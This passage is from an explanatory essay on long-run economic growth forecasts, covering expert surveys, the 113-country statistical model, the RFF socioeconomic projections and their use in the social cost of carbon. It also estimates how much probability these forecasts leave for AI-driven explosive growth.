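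One expert can determine the 1st percentile of the whole panel's forecast because the method averages probabilities. If one of ten equally weighted experts gives a 20% chance of collapse by 2300 and the other nine give almost none, the combined chance is about 2%, so the panel's 1st percentile is a collapse. Averaging the incomes that the experts forecast at each percentile could instead hide that expert's view.

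There is a reasonable argument for the exclusion. A government deciding whether to tighten a fuel-economy rule normally assumes that society will still exist to benefit from it. The damage from an extra ton of carbon dioxide means little in a world without a functioning economy. Formulas that give more weight to losses when people are poor can also produce enormous values as income approaches zero, so a small chance of collapse could account for most of the estimated social cost of carbon.

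However, the team excluded this economist because of the forecasts themselves, not because of a poor score on the test questions. This is hard to reconcile with the rules of the classical model. As Hanea and Nane describe it, the experts and analysts commit in advance to a method of combining the answers, so that nobody can adjust the result after seeing it. If the team wanted to rule out the end of civilisation, it could have told all ten economists to assume that it would not happen. Without that instruction, the other nine may have included different amounts of catastrophic risk in their answers.

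The exclusion also means that the percentiles describe only futures in which civilisation survives, so the 1st percentile of −0.6% isn't an estimate of the worst outcome with a one-in-a-hundred chance overall. The published explanation is only about collapse, so it is unclear whether the same economist also gave an unusually high chance to very fast growth.

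## Combining the model and the experts for the social cost of carbon

The Resources for the Future survey covered average income in the OECD at four dates, but a climate-economy model needs figures for every country and year. Rennert and colleagues took those figures from the 113-country model and used the survey to set the probability of each of the model's futures. They then added projections of population and emissions to produce the RFF-SPs, the institute's socioeconomic projections to 2300.

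The 113-country model produced 2,000 futures, which are equally likely under the model. Each is a set of paths for countries' GDP per capita from 2018 to 2300.

### Trimming the extreme paths

In a few of these futures, growth averages more than 5% a year or less than −1% for nearly three centuries. At 5% a year, income per person would be more than 800,000 times as high in 2300 as in 2021, for a world average of over $10 billion. At −1%, it would fall by more than 90%. Rennert and colleagues considered such outcomes implausible. They attributed them to the model's assumptions about the shape of its distributions, not to the data, because no country on record has grown or shrunk that fast for even a hundred years. After consulting James Stock, who helped develop the model, they limited how far a country's income could rise or fall.

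The limits depend on the horizon. For each horizon up to 150 years, the team found the fastest and slowest growth that any country had sustained for that long. Over 50 years, the extremes were −2.4% a year in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (1954–2004) and 7.0% in Equatorial Guinea (1958–2008). Long records exist for only a few countries, so the team also used the survey's 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles for growth to 2300, which were −0.88% and 5.1%. The looser of the two limits applies at every horizon.

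At 50 years, the historical limits are looser than the survey's, so a country's income can rise at most 29-fold or fall by at most 70%. No country has sustained growth above 3% for a century, so at 100 years the upper limit is the survey's 5.1%, which allows a 145-fold rise in income.

According to the paper's main text, the team omitted the extreme projections, but according to the appendix, it replaced values beyond a limit with that limit. The replacement changed less than 1% of the values in each tail. A future with runaway growth therefore stays in the set, but its growth is capped at the upper limit.

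The upper limit is loose, because growth of 5.1% a year would multiply income about a million times by 2300, more than the 800,000-fold rise that the team called implausible. The limit removes any explosive growth that the model might have produced, but most of the narrowing came from the next step.

### Reweighting the remaining paths

Rennert and colleagues first worked out what the distribution of OECD growth should look like in 2030, 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. For each date t and growth rate x, they averaged the probabilities of growth below x from the experts, E, and from the model, M:

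F_t(x) = w_t E_t(x) + (1 − w_t) M_t(x)

The experts' share, w_t, rises in a straight line from zero in 2030 to one in 2200, and from then on the distribution comes entirely from the experts. The share is 12% in 2050 and 41% in 2100, so the distribution for the rest of this century comes mostly from the model. The National Academies had advised giving experts more weight at longer horizons.

The team then reweighted the 2,000 futures to match these targets. Suppose the target for 2200 gives a 4% probability to growth between two rates, but 160 of the 2,000 futures, or 8%, fall in that range. Halving the weight of each of those futures corrects the mismatch, but it may upset the fit for another date, such as 2100. The procedure, called iterative proportional fitting, therefore cycles through the dates until all of them fit, while keeping the weights as nearly equal as possible.

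Reweighting changes how likely each future is, but not what happens in it. If an economist on the panel imagined a kind of growth that is in none of the 2,000 futures, no choice of weights could represent it. The survey also had no percentiles above the 99th. The experts could reduce the total probability of the futures beyond that point to 1%, but how that 1% is spread among them still depends on the model.

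The survey affects the forecasts for countries outside the OECD indirectly. A future with slow OECD growth usually has slow growth elsewhere too, because all countries in the model follow the global factor in the long run. The model alone forecasts how far each country is ahead of or behind that factor.

To turn the country growth paths into global projections, the team combined them with population projections in 10,000 random draws. It drew the two independently, so faster economic growth does not affect population growth. For the 71 countries missing from the model, which produce about 3% of world output, the team copied the growth of a country in the same region with similar income.

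The emissions projections came from a separate survey of ten specialists, who said how emissions would depend on economic growth. Several thought that fast growth would raise emissions until at least 2050 and then most likely lead to rapid and complete decarbonisation. This partly resolves the conflict Reguant saw between the two panels, because the growth economists, who linked fast growth to clean energy, may have been thinking of a later period.

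### The resulting distribution of world growth

*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) reports the distribution of growth in world GDP per capita from 2020 to 2300. The last column of the table is calculated from its figures.

| Percentile | Average growth, 2020–2300 (% a year) | Income in 2300 as a multiple of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.17 | 1.6 |
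| 50th | 0.88 | 12 |
| 95th | 2.7 | 1,700 |

The median is much lower than the 2.0% that the 113-country model forecasts for the next hundred years, partly because the economists on the panel expected slower growth.

The distribution is also lopsided, with the 95th percentile 1.8 points above the median and the 5th only 0.7 points below it. These figures are hard to reconcile with Reguant's description of the experts' beliefs as roughly symmetric and centred on about 2%. World income per person can grow more slowly than OECD income if population shifts towards poorer countries, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of more than a percentage point. The panel's median for OECD growth to 2300 was probably much closer to 1% than to 2%. The midpoint between its 1st and 99th percentiles is 1.9%, but the midpoint of a lopsided distribution differs from its median.

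In 2010, the US government's working group assumed that growth would decline in a straight line to zero after 2100. Growth of 1.8% a year until 2100, followed by that decline, would average about 1.2% from 2020 to 2300. The new median is lower than that, so the main change from 2010 is the range around the central path, not a more optimistic view of growth.

The RFF-SPs generally project slower growth than the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), the standard scenarios in climate research. The RFF-SP median is only slightly above SSP3, the pathway with the slowest growth. SSP1, SSP2 and SSP5 all lie above the median but within the 90% interval, so the pathways cover very little of the slower half of the distribution.

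For emissions, the pathways go too high, with SSP5-8.5 staying above the 99th percentile of the RFF-SPs until the middle of the next century. Christensen and colleagues had estimated a more than 35% chance of exceeding the similar RCP8.5. But their baseline assumed faster growth than the RFF-SPs and very limited climate policy, whereas the emissions specialists allowed for the policies they expected governments to adopt.

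### Why slow growth counts for more

Faster growth increases climate damage but also reduces its value in today's money, and the balance depends on η. To put a present value on damage in year t of one possible future, Rennert and colleagues multiply the damage by

(1 + ρ)^(−t) × (c_t/c_0)^(−η)

where c_t/c_0 is consumption per person in that year relative to today. This is the Ramsey formula from the introduction, applied to each future separately. If damage is proportional to income, the present value is proportional to (c_t/c_0)^(1−η). It falls as growth rises whenever η is above 1.

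Rennert and colleagues chose ρ and η so that the formula, combined with the RFF-SP growth paths, matches evidence on interest rates. Their preferred values are ρ = 0.2% and η = 1.24, which give a discount rate of about 2% over the first decade. For a rate of 3% over the same period, they use ρ = 0.8% and η = 1.57.

The next table applies the preferred values to an example, a harm 200 years from now that would cost $100 in today's economy. Its cost is assumed to rise in proportion to income. The three growth rates are the percentiles in the table above.

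| Average growth | Cost after 200 years | Value today, discount rate linked to growth | Value today, constant 2% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17% | $140 | $62 | $3 |
| 0.88% | $577 | $44 | $11 |
| 2.7% | $20,600 | $19 | $393 |

When the discount rate depends on growth, the harm counts for more than three times as much in the slow-growth future as in the fast-growth one. With a constant rate, the order is reversed, and the fast-growth future would account for 97% of the expected value if the three futures were equally likely. A constant rate gives the same weight to a dollar lost by someone 200 times as rich as we are and a dollar lost by someone barely richer than we are.

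Uncertainty about growth matters in its own right, too. Suppose that the average discount rate to year t has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the size of the damage does not depend on growth. The single rate that would give the same expected value is then

μ − ½σ²t

If the discount rate has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the certainty-equivalent rate is just under 1.9% for harm 100 years away and 1.75% for harm 200 years away. It falls because futures with low discount rates contribute a larger share of the expected value as the horizon lengthens. A wider growth distribution therefore raises the value of preventing distant harm even if average growth stays the same.

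Both effects depend on how damage varies with income, which economists summarise in a number called the climate beta. A beta of one means damage rises in proportion to income, and a beta of zero means the two are unrelated. The damage estimates in the 2021 paper come from the climate-economy model DICE, which implies a beta of about one.

Reguant questioned this choice. Reguant had expected accounting for income differences to raise the social cost of carbon, because climate damage falls most heavily on the poor and severe damage may go with slow growth. It lowered the cost instead, partly because the model assumed that the richest futures suffer the largest damage. Reguant suggested testing a range of betas and asking experts about them in future surveys. In the example above, a beta of zero would fix the cost at $100 in all three futures. Its value today would be $44 with slow growth, about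 $8 with median growth and nine cents with fast growth. If the three futures were equally likely, the slow-growth one would account for 85% of the total, up from half.

### How much the tails change the answer

Rennert and colleagues tested how much the tails affected the result by dropping the 1% of futures with the highest incomes in 2300 and the 1% with the lowest. The table shows the average social cost of carbon in 2020 dollars per ton, using the damage estimates from DICE.

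| Discount rate | All futures | Without the top and bottom 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to growth, starting near 3% | $61 | $61 |
| Linked to growth, starting near 2% | $168 | $168 |
| Constant 3% | $194 | $96 |
| Constant 2% | $1,557 | $450 |

With a constant 2% discount rate, dropping these few futures removes more than two-thirds of the estimate, and the richest ones must account for that reduction. With growth-linked rates, the average changes by less than 1.5%, even if the team drops the top and bottom 10%. But this test removes both ends at once, and the effects partly cancel, because dropping the poorest futures lowers the average and dropping the richest raises it. The test therefore doesn't show that slow growth is unimportant.

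The exact probability of very fast growth has little effect on a social cost of carbon calculated this way, because futures in which people are thousands of times richer add little to the total. But an error in that probability would matter a great deal to anyone using the same distribution to judge how likely such growth is.

One reason to use probabilities is that the pathways come with no weights. With a constant 3% discount rate, SSP5 gives a social cost of carbon of $188 a ton, and the other three pathways in the comparison give $43 to $67, so an average across them depends mainly on the weight given to SSP5.

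Greenstone (2021), who co-led the working group that produced the 2010 estimates, agreed in a comment on the paper that the five original scenarios had covered too little of the uncertainty. Greenstone described the trimming without objecting to it and welcomed the link between growth and the discount rate. Greenstone mainly criticized the paper's priorities, because it still relied on a damage formula with roots in the 1990s even though, in Greenstone's view, economists had made their greatest progress in measuring climate damage.

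### From the projections to an official price

The 2022 paper in *Nature* dealt with that criticism by estimating damage separately for deaths, farming, energy use and sea-level rise. Its average estimate of the social cost was $185 a ton, with a 90% range of $44 to $413. The US government was using $51 at the time. Müller, Stock and Watson, who built the 113-country model, co-wrote the paper, as did EPA staff.

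In this version, the climate beta differs between types of damage. The value of preventing a death rises in proportion to income per person, so the damage from heat deaths, which makes up $90 of the $185, does too. Farming shrinks as a share of the economy when countries get richer, and crop damage grows only with income per person raised to the power 0.69, so doubling income raises crop damage by about 61%. Slow-growth futures therefore influence the farming estimate even more than the mortality estimate.

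Rennert and colleagues also broke down the increase from $44 a ton, which DICE gives with its own inputs, to $185. Replacing DICE's growth, population and emissions projections, its climate model and its discounting method raised the figure to $59, at a starting discount rate of 3%. The new damage estimates raised it to $80, and lowering the starting discount rate to 2% raised it to $185. The growth projections are one of several changes behind the first $15 of the $141 increase. They also have an indirect effect, because the team used them to choose ρ and η.

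A review of the wider literature, *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024), found a similar result across 1,823 estimates from 147 studies. Uncertainty about growth, population and similar inputs accounted for 5% of the explained variation in the estimates, while discounting accounted for 25%. These figures somewhat understate the role of growth, because growth helps set the discount rate in many of the models.

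The EPA used the RFF-SPs in its 2023 report on the social cost of greenhouse gases and got a central estimate of $190 a ton. This is close to the *Nature* estimate because both use the same growth projections and a starting discount rate of 2%. Moore and colleagues think $190 is too low. They adjust the published estimates to reflect experts' views about the best models and discount rates, and get an average of $283.

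### The official status since 2025

Federal use of the social cost of carbon has depended heavily on who is president. During Donald Trump's first term, the government cut the figure to between $1 and $8 a ton by counting only damage within the United States and using higher discount rates, according to Greenstone. The Biden administration returned to $51 as an interim value before the EPA produced its new estimate.

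The second Trump administration disbanded the working group. The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules* reports that the administration also stopped using the social cost of carbon in federal rulemaking unless the law requires it. The government has not offered a revised growth distribution, since an analysis that leaves out climate damage does not need one.

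The new policy had its largest test on February 12, 2026, when the EPA revoked its 2009 endangerment finding, the legal basis for its limits on greenhouse gases, and ended the limits for cars and trucks. The agency's analysis ignored the effects on the climate, according to E&E News' *Inside EPA’s analysis for killing the endangerment finding*. In Trump's first term, the EPA had still applied the reduced figure. The administration says the repeal will save over $1.3 trillion, but that total includes none of the benefits of the limits, according to FactCheck.org's *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*. The law firm Davis Polk describes legal challenges to the repeal, so the courts may still reverse it.

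The social cost of carbon is still used outside the federal government. By 2021, at least eleven states were using it to set payments to producers of clean electricity, and Canada, Germany and several other countries had adopted some version of it. Pope (2026), in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*, reports that the Virginia governor's new energy plan refers to it. States can choose a value other than the EPA's 2023 estimate, so these policies are not all based on the RFF-SPs.

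## How much probability these distributions leave for explosive growth

None of the forecasters published a probability of explosive growth. Their distributions describe average growth over many decades, so to find the probability of a burst of 30% growth, we first have to calculate the average it would produce. The curve from the survey of growth to 2100 gives about a 1% chance of an average as high as a ten-year burst would produce. The chance of explosive growth is probably lower than that, because steady fast growth can produce the same average. The figure is low partly because growth has been steady for a long time, and partly because the forecasting methods would have left out an explosion whatever the record looked like.

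### From a burst to an average

Suppose that income per person grows by 1.9% a year, the rich countries' average since 1900, for 80 of the 90 years from 2010 to 2100, and by 30% a year for the other ten. Income then rises by a factor of

1.019^80 × 1.3^10 ≈ 62

and the average growth rate is 62^(1/90) − 1, or 4.7%. It makes no difference when the ten years fall.

The table repeats the calculation for bursts of other lengths. Its last column gives the chance of a higher average under a normal curve with a mean of 2.1% and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, both published by Christensen and colleagues. All the probabilities in this section are approximations that do not appear in the studies.

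| Years at 30% | Average growth, 2010–2100 | Income in 2100 as a multiple of 2010 | Chance of a higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 5.4 | 57% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 6.9 | 47% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 18 | 14% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 62 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 7.6% | 710 | 1 in 3 million |

A single year of 30% growth would meet the definition of explosive growth but leave the century's average close to the middle of the distribution. The ten-year burst is a useful test case because it is about the shortest that would show up in that average, and longer bursts have almost no probability under the curve.

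The 0.9% is sensitive to the width of the curve. The typical standard deviation in the economists' answers was 1.01 points by one kind of average and 1.23 by another, which would make the chance 0.5% or 1.7%. The 113-country model gives a similar result. A normal curve matched to its 67% interval for world growth over a hundred years gives about a 0.8% chance of growth above 4.4%, the average for a century with one explosive decade.

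### What a high average consists of

A 4.7% average can also come from growth of 4.7% every year. The survey included no question about which path the economists had in mind, but in the 113-country model, the equations show which path is more likely.

In that model, growth in the common path of the rich economies is the sum of a slowly changing local growth rate and short-lived shocks. Müller and colleagues report median estimates of 1.13 points for the typical size of swings in the local rate and 3.33 points for the long-run standard deviation of the shocks. Over ten years the shocks partly cancel, while the local rate barely moves, so the standard deviation of a ten-year average is about

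√(3.33²/10 + 1.13²) ≈ 1.5 points.

The model measures growth in logarithms, so 30% a year counts as 26.2 points. A decade at that rate would be about 24.4 points above the median long-run average of 1.85, or 16 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the chance of that is less than one in 10^50.

That number is too extreme to take literally, because uncertainty about the parameters makes extreme growth rates more likely. But even if the average growth rate and both standard deviations are all at the 95th percentile of their estimated ranges, the explosive decade is still almost ten standard deviations above the mean.

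A 90-year average of 4.7% is much more likely. Over that period the shocks add only about 0.35 points to the standard deviation of average growth, and slow swings in the local rate account for roughly 75% to 90% of the variance, depending on how uncertain today's local rate is. In a typical future with such a high average, the local rate climbs above 4% and stays there for most of the century. Nearly all of the model's 0.8% probability comes from such futures, in which the whole world grows as fast as a successful middle-income country.

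The projections to 2300 show the same problem more clearly. Twenty years of 30% growth and 260 years at the RFF-SPs' median rate of 0.88% would average 2.7% a year, which happens to be the RFF-SPs' 95th percentile for that period. The percentiles alone are therefore compatible with a one-in-twenty chance of two decades of explosive growth. But the underlying futures all come from the 113-country model, and none of them contains such growth, so reweighting them cannot add it.

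### The limits on extreme paths

The cap that Rennert and colleagues placed on each country's income would also limit an explosion, leaving room for one decade of 30% growth but not two. At 50 years, the cap allows income to rise about 29.5 times. Ten years at 30% and forty at 1.9% would just fit, multiplying income 29.3 times, but twenty years at 30% would multiply it 190 times even with no growth in the other thirty. At 100 years, the cap allows a 145-fold rise, while twenty years at 30% and eighty at 1.9% would produce an 857-fold one.

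The cap had little effect on the chance of explosive growth, which was already negligible in the model. The few values it lowered almost certainly came from fast growth that went on for too long. Rennert and colleagues blamed those values on distributional assumptions that also make short bursts of very fast growth almost impossible, but they did not correct for this second effect.

Their justification is that no country has grown so fast for so long. That is a good reason to doubt 5% growth until 2300, but a weaker one for ruling out a shorter burst, because the countries in the record had no technology that could replace most human labour. The 50-year cap has a similar weakness. It comes from Equatorial Guinea, where the discovery of oil made a small population much richer, and there is no particular reason the world's fastest possible growth should be the same.

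### How the pooling rule changes the tail

For the survey of growth to 2100, the result also depends on how one combines the economists' answers. The Modeling Uncertainty Project averaged their percentiles. The table compares its result with an average of their probabilities, using the normal curves the project fitted to the first 11 respondents' answers.

| Average growth above | Averaging percentiles | Averaging probabilities | Averaging probabilities, without economist 9 |
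|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% (5 years at 30%) | 19% | 22% | 16% |
| 4.7% (10 years at 30%) | 1.8% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| 7.6% (20 years at 30%) | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,300 |

The rule hardly matters at 3.3%, but it changes the answer by a factor of more than three at 4.7% and by a factor of about 400 at 7.6%. The 1.8% is higher than the 0.9% above because the combined curve from 2015 has a higher mean than the one published in 2018.

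Just over half of the 6.5% chance of growth above 4.7% comes from economist 9, whose central forecast was 4.3% and whose curve puts the chance at 37%. Economists 6 and 8 put it at 11% and 9%. Five of the 11 economists put it below 0.5%. About half of the chance of growth above 7.6% comes from economist 6, who expected ordinary growth of 2.2% but was very unsure of it.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains the difference. When one averages probabilities, the variance of the combined distribution is

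average variance + variance of the means.

The second term comes from the economists' disagreement about the central forecast. For these 11 economists the two terms are 1.75 and 0.72, which gives a standard deviation of 1.57 points. Averaging percentiles removes the second term and also shrinks the first if some economists are more confident than others. The project's combined standard deviation is only 1.15 points.

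Cooke, who also worked on the Resources for the Future survey, cites the survey by Christensen and colleagues as an example of percentile averaging. In 49 earlier expert studies that included questions with known answers, Cooke found that averaged percentiles failed a standard test of statistical accuracy 28 times, while equally weighted averages of probabilities failed it twice. These results show that percentile averaging tends to give ranges that are too narrow, but the test uses only the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so it doesn't directly measure accuracy at the 99th.

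Averaging percentiles can sometimes give the better forecast. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* proves that averaging percentiles gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, and always a lower variance. This helps if each expert is too cautious and gives too wide a range, because averaging probabilities adds the experts' disagreement to that excess width. The paper's data come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose participants regularly forecast GDP growth and inflation and soon learn how accurate they were. Economists who forecast growth to 2100 get no such feedback, so the argument is less convincing for their forecasts.

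Averaging probabilities seems better for a question about rare outcomes, because averaging percentiles can hide a minority view. But 6.5% is not an estimate of the chance of explosive growth either. Economist 9's curve has 90% of its probability above 2.8%, which looks more like a belief in strong, steady growth than in a sudden acceleration. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports that every economist in the published survey gave at least a 90% chance to growth below 5%. Economist 9's fitted curve gives that only a 73% chance, so the answer may have changed or been dropped before publication. In that case, 3.5% is the more relevant figure.

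### Unlikely futures and futures the model cannot produce

Growth of 4% a year for a century is unlikely in the 113-country model. Some combinations of the model's parameters and shocks produce it, but the historical data make those combinations improbable. Different data would have made them more probable.

Explosive growth driven by AI has no such combination. In theories of how it might happen, higher output pays for more machines or research, which raises output further, but the model has no equation in which output affects the growth rate. It can produce a decade of growth at 30% a year only through an extremely unlikely series of favourable shocks, which would be a different event from the one people mean when they ask about AI.

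If growth climbed from 2% to 5% and then to 10% over the coming decades, an economist who re-estimated the model on the new data would get a higher average and larger swings. The model would still forecast a fall in growth back towards its average, because its equations allow no other outcome. Under a theory in which higher output raises growth, the same data could be the start of explosive growth.

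Müller and colleagues do not claim more for the model than this. Their premise is that the process behind the past century's growth is a "useful starting point" for projecting the next. The result is a forecast on the condition that the process continues. If q is the probability that a different process replaces it, the overall chance of explosive growth is

(1 − q) × P(explosion if the old process continues) + q × P(explosion under a new process).

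In the 113-country model, the chance of explosive growth is practically zero if growth keeps following the process it describes. The model contains no information about the chance that a new process will begin and cause an explosion. Two people could therefore agree about every figure in the model and still reach different totals. Someone who saw a 10% chance of a new process and a 50% chance of an explosion under it would get a total of 5%, while someone who thought a new process almost impossible would get a total close to zero.

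The surveys are different, because an economist can imagine a new process and include it in the answer. The questions did not rule out explosive growth, so the low probabilities respondents gave it are at least partly judgements. How informative those probabilities are depends on the questions and on who answered them.

### A record that starts in 1900

The 113-country model uses data from 1900 onward, and the economists surveyed about growth to 2100 saw charts covering 1900 to 2000. Rich countries' growth shows no upward trend over that period. The acceleration from near-stagnation to modern growth mostly happened earlier, so neither source contains an example of growth rising permanently to a much higher level.

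One reason to start in 1900 is practical, since earlier figures are unreliable and cover few countries. A more substantial reason is that the twentieth century brought many technologies that people expected to transform the economy, including electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet, yet growth in the leading economies stayed at about 2% a year. Anyone who says the next technology will be different has to explain why. Davidson accepts that growth shows no sign of speeding up and that recent data suggest it is slowing down.

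This is strong evidence against expecting another useful invention to accelerate growth. It is weaker evidence against expecting an acceleration from a technology that could do nearly all human work, because no earlier invention could. Production still required people after each of those inventions, and the number of people did not rise in response to higher output.

Davidson also argues that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out an increase. A simple calculation supports this. If the chance of a switch to explosive growth were a constant 1% a year, there would be a 30% probability of seeing no switch in 120 years, so the record is compatible with that chance. Yet the same chance would make a switch more likely than not within the next 75 years. A constant chance of 3% a year fits the record badly, because the probability of seeing no switch in 120 years would then be less than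 3%.

A longer record gives mixed evidence about explosive growth. Nobody thinks that world output grew by 30% a year at any time in the past 10,000 years. If the yearly chance of a switch to such growth had been constant, this record would rule out a chance much above 0.03%, or about 2% over 75 years. But according to Davidson's figures, the growth rate rose about a hundredfold over those 10,000 years, so a constant chance describes the period poorly. Although the longer record makes 30% growth look more exceptional, it also shows that large increases in the growth rate are less unusual than they might seem from a shorter one.

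Davidson would give the recent growth record more weight in forecasts of the near future and the long record more weight at longer horizons. That is a reasonable compromise, and the choice of record matters most for a forecast to 2100 or 2300. The survey team had looked at hundred-year growth rates back to the year 1000 but left them out of the charts it showed the economists.

### Normal shocks and a return to the average

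The statistical models have thin upper tails because shocks to average growth in them follow a normal distribution and growth eventually returns to its long-run average. Müller and Watson make the related assumption in their single-country method that growth is second-order stationary, which means that its mean, its variance and the relationship between one period and the next stay the same over time.

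The normal distribution is easy to defend for ordinary growth, because average growth over many years combines many small influences. This reasoning does not apply to explosive growth, which would be a single influence much larger than all the others together.

The chance of explosive growth depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom has far fatter tails than a normal one. If ten-year growth rates followed it, with the same mean and standard deviation as before, the chance of a decade at 30% would be about one in 19,000. Under the normal distribution, it is less than one in 10^50. A century of data contains only ten separate decades, too few to reliably distinguish the two distributions that far from the centre.

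The chance of at least one such decade in a century would still be about one in 2,000. Replacing the normal distribution with a fatter-tailed one avoids absurdly small probabilities, but explosive growth remains very unlikely. It would also be a matter of very good luck under this distribution, whereas most people who expect explosive growth think that something would cause it.

The local growth rate's tendency to return to an average matters more. Even if that rate had a standard deviation of two percentage points, the most the 113-country model's prior allows, a local rate of 30% would be 12 standard deviations above its average.

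History supports this assumption reasonably well. Rich countries' growth rose to 2.9% a year after 1960 and fell to 1.4% after 1990. The obvious alternative, in which the growth rate wanders without any pull towards an average, produced far too wide a range in Lunsford and West's tests. It would also make a collapse as likely as an explosion, which is a strange way to represent the possible effects of AI.

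Müller and colleagues were right not to widen the model in that way. The problem is using its upper tail to answer a question about acceleration. The return to average growth within the modern period is estimated, but the claim that no new period can begin is an assumption that the data since 1900 cannot test.

### Percentiles that stop at the 90th or the 99th

In the survey to 2100, the economists gave no percentile above the 90th, so Davidson points out that their answers are compatible with every economist giving explosive growth a 9% chance. Davidson thinks this is unlikely, because normal curves fit the answers well and would give explosive growth far less than a 1% chance.

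The fit to a normal curve limits how much probability of explosive growth could be hidden. Suppose an economist forecasts ordinary growth with a normal curve that has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, then adds some chance of growth far above that range. The table shows the three percentiles the economist would report.

| Chance of explosive growth | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
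|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 2% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| 9% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

A 9% chance of explosive growth would push up the 90th percentile and make the answers visibly lopsided, so the normal curves would have fitted badly if most of the economists had believed in a chance that high. A 2% chance changes one answer by a tenth of a point, and even a 5% chance might not show up in the answers of people who use round numbers. The survey is therefore decent evidence that most of the panel gave explosive growth less than about a 5% chance. It can't distinguish a 2% chance from practically zero, and the published curve puts it at practically zero.

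The Resources for the Future survey did better by asking for the 99th percentile and a description of the future that would produce it. Its combined distributions for the OECD were narrower than the 113-country model's at every date and had lower medians. A normal curve fitted to the model's OECD forecast puts only 1% of its probability above average growth of 3.9% a year over a hundred years. A decade of 30% annual growth between 2020 and 2100 would raise the average for that period to about 5% a year. The panel's combined distributions therefore probably implied a chance well below 1% of such a decade before 2100.

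Asking about still higher percentiles would not have helped much, because few people can tell a one-in-a-hundred outcome from a one-in-a-thousand one. It would have been better to ask directly for the probability of explosive growth. Neither survey did so, understandably, since neither team was studying explosive growth.

### Who answered, and when

Panels of 13 and ten people are a normal size for expert elicitation, but they can easily miss an unusual opinion. If one growth economist in ten took explosive growth seriously, a random panel of 13 would include none of them about 25% of the time, and a panel of ten about 35% of the time. Including or leaving out one person who gives it a 30% chance would move the average probability by two or three percentage points. The panels were also not random, because both teams relied on recommendations from other economists, which favours people whose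 views the profession already respects.

Economists who study growth are still the obvious people to ask, and the second panel included several who had thought hard about technology. However, Davidson notes that long-run forecasting is not a major specialism in the field. The economists in the first survey rated their own expertise at six out of ten on average. Their survey included a warm-up question about recent US growth but did not mention AI or the earlier acceleration in growth. Davidson thinks mentioning these might have raised their estimates.

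They might have, but a questionnaire that opened with a chart of accelerating growth and a paragraph about AI would have been at least as leading as one that opened with a century of steady growth. Still, a low estimate from people nobody had asked to think about explosive growth is weak evidence that they would reject it after thinking about it.

A simpler limitation is that the forecasts predate almost all the evidence about what AI systems can do. Both teams had finished their interviews and questionnaires by the end of 2020, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The economists knew that AI was a possibility, but we can't tell from their forecasts which way the later evidence would have moved them.

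### What climate policy needs

The people who built the projections can reply that they were estimating the cost of carbon emissions, and that a thin upper tail has little effect on that estimate if the discount rate rises with growth. An explosive decade would leave people about 11 times as rich as ten years of growth at 1.9%. With Rennert and colleagues' preferred value of 1.24 for η in the discounting formula, and with damage proportional to income, the present value of all later damage would fall by 44%. If such a decade had a 5% chance of happening soon, the expected value of that damage would fall by about 2%, or by about 5% if damage did not rise with income. Either change is small compared with the effect of choosing a different damage estimate or a different starting discount rate.

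The reply therefore works for the social cost of carbon if the discount rate depends on growth, but not if the rate is constant, because the same 5% chance would then raise the expected damage by about half. The calculation also leaves out how explosive growth might affect emissions or the cost of removing carbon dioxide from the air.

Rennert and colleagues give a further, less convincing reason for relying on history. They write that historical data may be a reasonable guide to population and economic activity but not to emissions, which depend on policies and uncertain improvements in technology outside the range of the record. Emissions had already begun to break with the past, since governments had adopted climate policies and clean energy had become much cheaper, while the growth data showed no comparable break. But if technology can take emissions outside the historical range, it could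 do the same to growth, and a forecaster needs evidence other than the growth record to judge how likely that is.

The discounting formula makes the upper tail unimportant, but the tail can still matter for other uses of the forecasts. Christensen and colleagues say their wider range of growth rates has important implications for social insurance programmes in the United States. These programmes pay future benefits out of future incomes, so a decade that made people 11 times richer would transform the programmes' finances.

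## Models that allow growth to accelerate

According to Davidson, the growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred years to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If this pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within decades. Forecasts based on data since 1900 leave out this long-run acceleration. Some statistical models cover the whole period, and some growth theories try to explain the acceleration by assuming that higher output leads to more ideas and workers, which raise output further. Both approaches give explosive growth a much higher probability than forecasts based only on data since 1900.

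### Roodman's model of world output since 10,000 BCE

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. At the start, about four million people lived at subsistence level and produced $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars. By 2019, world output was $73.6 trillion. Without random shocks, the model is

growth rate = sY^B + δ

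where Y is world output, s reflects how much output people reinvest and how productive the investment is, and δ is a constant that is negative if knowledge and equipment decay. If B is zero, growth is constant. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles.

Under this equation, output reaches infinity in finite time. The table illustrates this for an economy that starts with 3% growth and has no decay or shocks. Each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2.

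| Doubling | Years it takes | Total years so far | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 19.2 | 19 | 4.4% |
| 2nd | 13.1 | 32 | 6.4% |
| 3rd | 9.0 | 41 | 9.4% |
| 4th | 6.1 | 47 | 14% |
| 5th | 4.2 | 52 | 20% |
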